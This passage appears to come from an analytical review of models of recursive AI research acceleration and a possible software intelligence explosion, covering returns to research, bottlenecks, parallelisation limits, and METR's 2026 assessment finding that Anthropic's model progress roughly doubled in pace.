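Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, summarise a model that seems to point the other way. It covers the whole economy, including software and chip research, and lets extra output pay for more computing. If AI took over 13% of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth. At 8%, long-run growth would only double, so the last few percentage points matter far more than the first. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished much less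 for chips than elsewhere.

The 13% figure depends on assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out weak links. Suppose AI makes 13% of tasks a thousand times as productive. With an elasticity of 1, output rises 2.5-fold, and it would keep rising if AI improved further. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise by more than 15%. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI.

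In their model, fast enough automation can still offset these bottlenecks. With 90% of tasks automated, output can rise at most tenfold, but that maximum doubles whenever the share of work left to people halves. If that share halves every year, steadily improving AI can keep raising output. If automation stalls at 90%, the gain remains limited to tenfold.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the speed of automation. Earlier machines took over many kinds of work without causing explosive growth, which favours Jones's view. AI is spreading through research tasks unusually fast, which favours the view of Davidson and colleagues, but the last tasks could be much harder to automate than those AI has already taken over. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest.

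Davidson and colleagues point out that growth in a loop only just above the threshold could take many decades to become extreme. In one rough calculation, fully automating software research and automating a little elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years, but the calculation leaves out bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model includes bottlenecks but covers only AI labour replacing human labour, so a shortage of experiment compute could still stop a loop that accelerates in the model.

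### Training time and work that can't run in parallel

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every round of improvement needed such a run, a company could complete at most four rounds a year. If each of those four rounds doubled software quality, it would still increase 16-fold every year, though its growth rate wouldn't rise.

Companies can avoid some of this waiting by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, which takes less time than starting again. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of capability sooner. If efficiency doubled, a three-month run might take six weeks. But a company might instead spend the full three months on a better model, especially if its competitors did. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

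Buying more chips doesn't remove all of the waiting, because many steps in training depend on the results of earlier ones. Experiments can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose finding a better training method takes five week-long experiments, and researchers have to see each result before they can design the next test. A hundred teams could follow different lines of research and choose the best, but they would all still need five weeks.

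In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models of the research loop overlook limits on how much work can be done in parallel. These models allow for "stepping on toes", where each added researcher contributes less, but progress in them can still become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

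Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulation of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets more of them contribute to one project. If a company has 100,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 5,000, adding another 100,000 won't help until it can coordinate more of them.

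What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate without further acceleration. An r above 1 is still necessary for a loop on fixed inputs to take off, but no longer sufficient.

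*The Novelty Bottleneck* cites another of Brooks's observations, that a team's communication burden rises with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Coordination should be easier for AI agents than for people, because agents can start with the same knowledge and share code and complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many agents can work together. After that, further progress would again depend on better coordination methods.

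Copies of one model are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but they also tend to make the same mistakes and try the same ideas, which makes many of them redundant. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's agents are much less diverse than a human team, though companies may eventually be able to train agents whose thinking varies more than people's does.

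None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, and Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological one. AI researchers could also become more capable individually, which would help even if adding more of them no longer did. The argument casts more doubt on forecasts of when an explosion would happen. These forecasts rely on models that, as Chan and colleagues note, economists have checked only against growth of a few per cent a year.

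A developer can have ten agents write ten features at once, but if each database change depends on how the last one worked on the live servers, she still has to release them one at a time.

Researchers could measure how well AI work divides among agents before full automation arrives. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time. The test would show the limit on useful group size, where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise.

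## What models of a software-only intelligence explosion predict

A software-only intelligence explosion is a drastic speed-up of AI progress driven by better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Models of one start from nearly the same equation, but their results range from ten years of progress in one year to a feedback loop that slows down. The models differ mainly in what share of the research is done by AI at the start, and in whether chips, experiments or training time limit progress afterwards.

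### A simulation that begins with full automation

In March 2025 Eth and Davidson argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated how fast and how far progress would go in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900, while its stock of chips stays fixed throughout.

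Having 30 times as many automated researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, speeds up software progress by less than 900 times because they share the same chips and duplicate some of each other's work. In a simple formula that allows for both effects, the faster thinking speeds up progress 5.5-fold and the extra researchers speed it up another 2.8-fold, for a total of 15. Five human AI researchers gave survey answers that imply a factor of about 10, or 28 when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Forethought settled on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It chose low values partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

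Progress after this jump depends on r. The simulation uses a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Unlike many published estimates, this median is already reduced to account for a fixed supply of chips. r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the best software the hardware allows. Forethought guesses that this limit is between a million and ten quadrillion times the starting efficiency, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

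Running the simulation with many random combinations of these values gives the following odds.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

"Progress" here includes gains that previously came from adding chips. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so a company with a fixed supply of chips needs six years' worth of software gains to make three years' worth of progress.

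Most of the three-year result comes from the initial jump. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays at that pace, a year brings four years' worth of overall progress. At the median values, feedback adds little because the pace has increased by less than a third by the time r falls below 1, which happens once efficiency has risen about 70-fold. A run that starts at 16 times the recent pace with an r of 0.9 slows down from the first day but still makes three years' worth of progress within the year, so the 57% is not the probability of a self-sustaining loop.

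Ten years' worth of AI progress in one year requires stronger assumptions. Forethought considers it plausible if the limit on software efficiency is more than ten billion times the starting level and r stays high until software gets close to that limit. Thirty years' worth would take either far more room for improvement than the simulation allows or an entirely new approach to AI.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The distance to the limit is especially uncertain. The model assumes smooth trends, so it probably underestimates both the chance of a radical breakthrough and the chance that current methods stop working soon after full automation. The simulation doesn't include pauses to check that new AI models are safe or legal. The formula for research effort sets the elasticity of substitution between labour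 and compute to 1, which rules out the compute ceiling that Whitfill and Wu considered.

In another version, AI starts by speeding up software progress by only 10%, and its contribution grows over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But Forethought also used higher values for r and the distance to the limit, because this version starts before people and weaker AI have found the next few years' improvements. Those values probably explain more of the increase than the gradual start does.

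### Nine doublings in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues also assume full automation, but they do only a single calculation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Under the standard equation, each doubling of software quality takes 0.76 times as long as the last (2^(1.01−1.40)). They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

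The growth rate rises by 31% with each doubling, so it passes ten times its starting value during the ninth. The nine doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is 512 times as good, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the equation still held, infinitely many more doublings would occur within the next two months, so some factor the equation leaves out would have to slow progress almost immediately.

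Chan and colleagues leave out limits on compute and data for simplicity. They also leave out the initial jump in pace when millions of AI researchers join the company, which makes their calculation more conservative than Forethought's simulation in this respect. It starts at today's pace and takes about eight doublings to reach the speed at which Forethought's median run begins.

The value of λ matters too, and 1.40 is unrealistically high. With the same r but a λ of 0.75, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months instead of 17.

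The result could be very different if the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill's correction for this cuts λ to about a third, or 0.46. Each doubling would then take 1.46 times as long as the last, and the same nine doublings would take about 24 years instead of 17 months. Chan and colleagues give the 17-month figure only on the condition that r stays high and no other bottleneck appears, so it illustrates what an r of 1.4 would mean but is a poor forecast.

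Nobody knows when the seventeen months would begin. Chan and colleagues extend a recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and find that AI could handle months-long research projects by mid-2028, but handling such projects is not the same as doing all of the research.

### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about AI companies as they are now, with people still doing much of the work. They rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three factors:

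(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is r, where research inputs include chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treat each additional point as the same proportional gain. On this scale, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The product exceeds 1 only if the remaining factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

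The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, and the product is

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

By this estimate, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, which would have required a gain of about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

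The 0.6 may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a poll about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. With Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, the product falls to about 0.4, and with Greenblatt's 1.55 it falls to about 0.2. But the return to research could be higher than assumed, which would raise the product. If algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year while research inputs only tripled, the return is 2.1, and the product is 1.2 with the staff's fourfold figure and 0.8 with Kwa's. The loop probably hasn't been sustaining itself, but this calculation can't establish that firmly.

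This is consistent with estimates that put r above 1, because the threshold is 1 only when AI does all the research. By the 9% estimate, 1% better software now provides only about 0.6% more research effort, so the threshold today is about 1.7. Chan and colleagues use an r of 1.4, which would be below today's threshold but above the threshold after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of capability on research is growing. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points can hide this growth. In the extreme case where the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

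They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A company would be unlikely to do this unless the models had become much more useful. But the increase also means that research inputs have lately grown faster than the calibration assumes, so the return to research may be below 1. Chan and colleagues interpret the calibration as a sign that newer models are approaching the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that models will cross it soon.

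### Narrow and broad acceleration

Crossing the threshold might speed up only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms. Broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy, would not speed up unless better algorithms kept improving them fast enough.

Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.3, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes further gains 0.5% less effective at improving broad capabilities, perhaps because data for them is running short. To find out whether broad capabilities accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues add this change of −0.5 to the total elasticity, which gives 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. Since this is below 1, growth in broad capabilities slows even as algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

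These models predict that a narrow acceleration will come first, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software, games and mathematics. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and help design new materials while making slow progress in fields where results are harder to check. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly cautions that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of models good at work whose quality can't be scored automatically.

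The split may not last. A narrow system used only to raise its own benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in nearly every field. Forethought's simulation can't represent any of this, because it measures AI with a single number.

### The time between rounds

The models so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in software immediately produced better researchers. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as a series of rounds and examines how long each one takes, which Ord calls the generation time. This ranges from seconds, for a change to a harness, to decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines.

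Ord proves that software can become infinitely good in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. They fit if each round takes half as long as the one before, as with Yudkowsky's chip engineers, and even a fixed gain in each round is then enough. If instead the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a hundred rounds take 5.2 years and a million take 14.4, with no upper limit on the total. Software then never becomes infinitely good in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

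Progress can still accelerate if rounds stop getting shorter. With the equation and values that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 17 months. If the AI researchers instead improve only every three months, when a new model replaces the old one, and software improves at a constant speed in between, this takes 27 months. The growth rate keeps rising after that, but without the impossible number of doublings that the original calculation produces in the two months after month 17.

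Ord finds it plausible that each round would bring the same percentage gain, in which case the acceleration ends once rounds can't get any shorter. Company data from before that point could look just like the start of a much bigger explosion.

Forethought tested the effect of training time by assuming that whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long. The company therefore uses some of its efficiency gains to speed up training instead of improving its models. This hardly changed the odds, but the test assumes that training time can keep shrinking, which Ord doubts.

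Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't show whether an explosion is under way, because the answer depends on all future returns and round lengths. If Cunningham and colleagues' product rose above 1 for a year, that would be evidence of acceleration but not proof that it would last. Ord suggests that companies report how long their rounds take. A fast but steady pace could be dangerous too, since a company that worked ten times as fast without accelerating would make a decade's progress every year.

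### Models in which progress fades

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. In their model, agents can reach only up to a certain height. The agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply, but once those are gone, extra agents find almost nothing.

METR found a similar pattern when it spent more and more on having agents speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact level at which they stopped means little.

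The apple-picking model predicts that returns will diminish in any feedback loop that keeps using the same AI model, including a developer's tooling loop. A research loop can escape this if its improvements lead to a new AI model that can make harder improvements. Its returns will still diminish if each new AI model is only slightly more capable than the last and each remaining improvement is much harder than the one before.

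Fixed chips could also cause a fade, because some algorithms work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000. Beyond that, better algorithms achieve nothing until the company gets more chips.

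Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, in reply to this argument, that researchers may have discovered algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. The history of AI offers little evidence of how well this would work, since the leading companies have never had to try it for long.

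In Tadepalli's model, which lets automation advance gradually, progress accelerates about as often as it fades. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges that published evidence supports, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough, but software efficiency improved too slowly to supply the necessary labour. Only automation was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in the remaining 7%.

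Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The breakdown by rate of efficiency progress is more informative. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth led to acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove only 24%.

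The table shows which assumption most influences each result. It includes Trammell's argument that a company can use only so many AI researchers at once.

| Model | Share of research AI does | Result | Assumption with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | All | 57% chance of three years' progress in one | Software progress becomes about eight times as fast at the start |
| Chan and colleagues | All | Ten times today's pace after 17 months | r stays near 1.4, and neither compute nor data runs short |
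| Cunningham and colleagues | Part, as today | Product of 0.6, so no self-sustaining loop yet | An extra ECI point raises research productivity by only 9% |
| Tadepalli | A growing part | Acceleration in 49% of random draws | How fast software efficiency improves |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | A growing part, then all | Acceleration, then fast but steady growth, then a plateau | Rounds can't become shorter than some minimum |
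| Trammell | All | Possibly no lasting acceleration, even with r above 1 | How fast companies learn to coordinate more AI researchers |
| Apple-picking model | Whatever agents can reach | Gains fade until a better model arrives | Agents can find only the easier improvements |

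## Whether AI progress has sped up inside AI companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly concludes that Anthropic's models improved at a fairly steady pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and about twice as fast in the following year. For the assessment, Anthropic gave outsiders access to much of its internal data. A doubled pace is compatible with most models of the research loop, including some in which the loop soon fades, so the important questions are why the pace doubled and whether it is still rising.

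### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on training compute, headcount, AI use, and benchmark scores for both public and unreleased models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

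Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders can examine the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR's judgement on most of the rest.

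There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. On the other hand, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the project.

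### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In a common version,

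expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, because other models' results show how hard each one is. Few results link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with ordinary ECI scores.

To measure a change of pace, one fits a straight line to the scores over time before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. By dprkay's reading of the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR's line since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year. The slope ratio is 1.9, so the earlier line must have risen by about 15 points a year.

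| METR's estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using the redacted evidence too | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The interval in the first row accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. Other defensible methods give speed-ups as low as 10%. METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The benchmark analysis alone therefore makes some acceleration likely but gives little indication of its size. METR's confidence in a doubling comes largely from evidence it can't publish, and its staff weren't unanimous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly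 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to "most" of those who worked on the assessment.

The newest models are also the hardest to score, because they get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. If a is 0.1, a ten-point gain in ability raises the score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's starting ability. On a benchmark forty points easier, the same gain raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. The slope since October 2025 depends on these models.

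If each AECI point represents the same proportional gain, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for the ECI, a steeper straight line only means faster exponential growth. Acceleration would make the line keep bending upwards.

AECI also measures only well-specified tasks, with answers that can be marked right or wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The company compares this to an engineer's career, in which a beginner fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Models could start improving twice as fast at the first job without improving any faster at the third. Two models that roughly tie on the ECI scored 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tests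 using its own staff's work, which suggests that such differences are real.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic now improves its models at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025.

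Anthropic gave METR figures for the compute it used in each kind of training, and METR is confident that faster growth in this compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would add about the same number of points every year, so it could explain part of the original 15 points but none of the additional 14.

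This argument leaves out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI lets researchers prepare K times as many experiments and the company supplies K times the compute to run them, software improves K times as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

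Remarks by Anthropic's researchers support the idea that compute mattered. One said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. The weak point in the case for compute is the assumption that the company can always get another chip at the same price, when it may have to take chips from training or paying customers. If extra compute gets steeply more expensive, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. But for AI to account for 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

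METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic added research chips because AI had made them more useful, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI, and METR can fairly attribute it to AI. But a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. On Greenblatt's assumptions, a 2.5-fold uplift makes overall progress only 1.44 times as fast if experiment compute stays on its earlier trend. If experiment compute also rises 2.5-fold above that trend, overall progress doubles, but more than half of that speed-up would disappear without the extra chips.

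METR saw no obvious bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Tadepalli's reading is that Anthropic won't run short of compute for experiments because it can keep adding more. METR's finding is therefore a good reason to expect another fast year at Anthropic, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

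METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

METR had been pressing Anthropic on this subject since the spring. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it. It also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere.

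Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises Anthropic's public risk report from August, which described the company's AI research as significantly faster because of AI assistance, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports, however, that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

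Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, though nobody can measure that pace precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions for meeting the threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

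In early November, in its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, replied that the company seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But Anthropic's statement is a forecast based on information that outsiders can't see, so it doesn't confirm METR's estimate.

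Both depend on the choice of baseline. METR says its own estimate could be too high, among other reasons, because progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

### More AI in research, and what comes out

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research work AI does. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) discusses an OpenAI report in which researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold after July, on top of the earlier 100-fold growth in coding models' share of research compute. Code per contributor grew similarly, and a naive reading would be that staff had become eight times as productive.

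The number of experiments per researcher, however, almost stopped rising. Agents now do several times as much work per experiment as they did in the summer. This could be good for OpenAI if agents design better experiments or analyse the results more thoroughly. It could also mean that researchers have all the code they can use and are waiting for chips, as the Anthropic researcher's remark would suggest. Or much of the additional agent work may be worth very little.

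Agent use is an input to research, and it can rise whether its returns are increasing or diminishing. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings. If research output had doubled once over the same months, and only because of the agents, each doubling of agent use would have raised output by just 11%. A company might still pay for this while agents are cheap compared with its researchers' time. Its spending on agents would then grow much faster than the benefit, and charts of agent use would show explosive growth. Measuring returns requires comparing the growth in inputs with a separate measure of progress, so METR's benchmark analysis is more informative than any of these figures. Similarly, AI may do a rising share of the work without speeding up research much, if the tasks left to people limit the overall speed.

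Grendel1209 regards OpenAI's report as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's best models aren't far behind Anthropic's, and its researchers use them heavily. If agents had doubled the pace at one company, they should have produced a very noticeable speed-up at the other. This comparison is reasonable, but the flat number of experiments is weak evidence against a speed-up, because researchers can develop better training methods with the same number of experiments if they choose the experiments better.

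### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra starts from METR's doubling in the pace of AI progress and works out how much AI must be helping researchers. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which aren't growing any faster. Algorithms therefore have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast; if they account for half, three times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's findings and uses a range of two to three.

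Algorithmic research needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two are equally important and compute stays on its old trend, the contribution of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires a four- to ninefold rise. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the uplift in labour must be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

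The tenfold estimate is far above those from earlier in the year, such as Kwa's 2.5. Models have improved since then, so uplift may have risen a great deal. But the tenfold figure also depends on compute staying on trend. If Anthropic expanded its experiment compute in step with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli thinks it would, an uplift of two to three would have been enough to double the pace at first. Staff reports aren't reliable enough to show whether uplift is closer to tenfold or to two to three, since earlier surveys showed how easily people overestimate AI's help.

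The last step is to assume that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers more and so producing better models sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Mowshowitz similarly finds that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement.

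Such dates depend heavily on how strongly progress compounds. Suppose the pace doubles every time models make as much progress as they used to make in two years. At today's doubled pace, the next two years' worth takes twelve months, the one after that takes six, then three, and so on, so unlimited progress fits into two years. If each doubling instead requires four years' worth of progress, the first takes 24 months and the whole process takes four years. If each doubling requires more progress than the last, the explosion may never come. METR has observed only one doubling, which isn't enough to predict how much progress the next one will require.

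The extrapolation also holds only if benchmark gains reflect the abilities that research requires, including judgement about goals, and if chips and training time don't slow progress. METR's failure to find bottlenecks makes both conditions more plausible for the coming year. It is weaker evidence for later years, when researchers working at ten or twenty times today's speed could run into limits that nobody has met yet.

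### One-time changes that would look similar

The pace may have doubled because of a one-time change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the progress of OpenAI's models on the ECI also became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and their progress, too, looks roughly linear before and after the break. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

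METR's evidence only partly resolves this. METR agrees that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025, but attributes most of the remaining acceleration to AI, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. Cotra's argument about easy ideas partly supports METR's view, because a single new method should bring a burst of discoveries that then slows down. But OpenAI's models kept improving at their faster pace, at first without much help from agents, so a new kind of training can apparently supply improvements for a long time.

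One unusually good model may also be distorting the trend. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the line through its earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above it. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The recent internal models rule this out, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. In that case, progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's single line suggests.

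Industry-wide trends can also mislead because they can accelerate even when no single company does. Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. The ECI's leading edge can similarly steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR avoided this problem by following a single company, but its result therefore can't show that the whole industry has accelerated.

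### Telling a faster pace from a rising one

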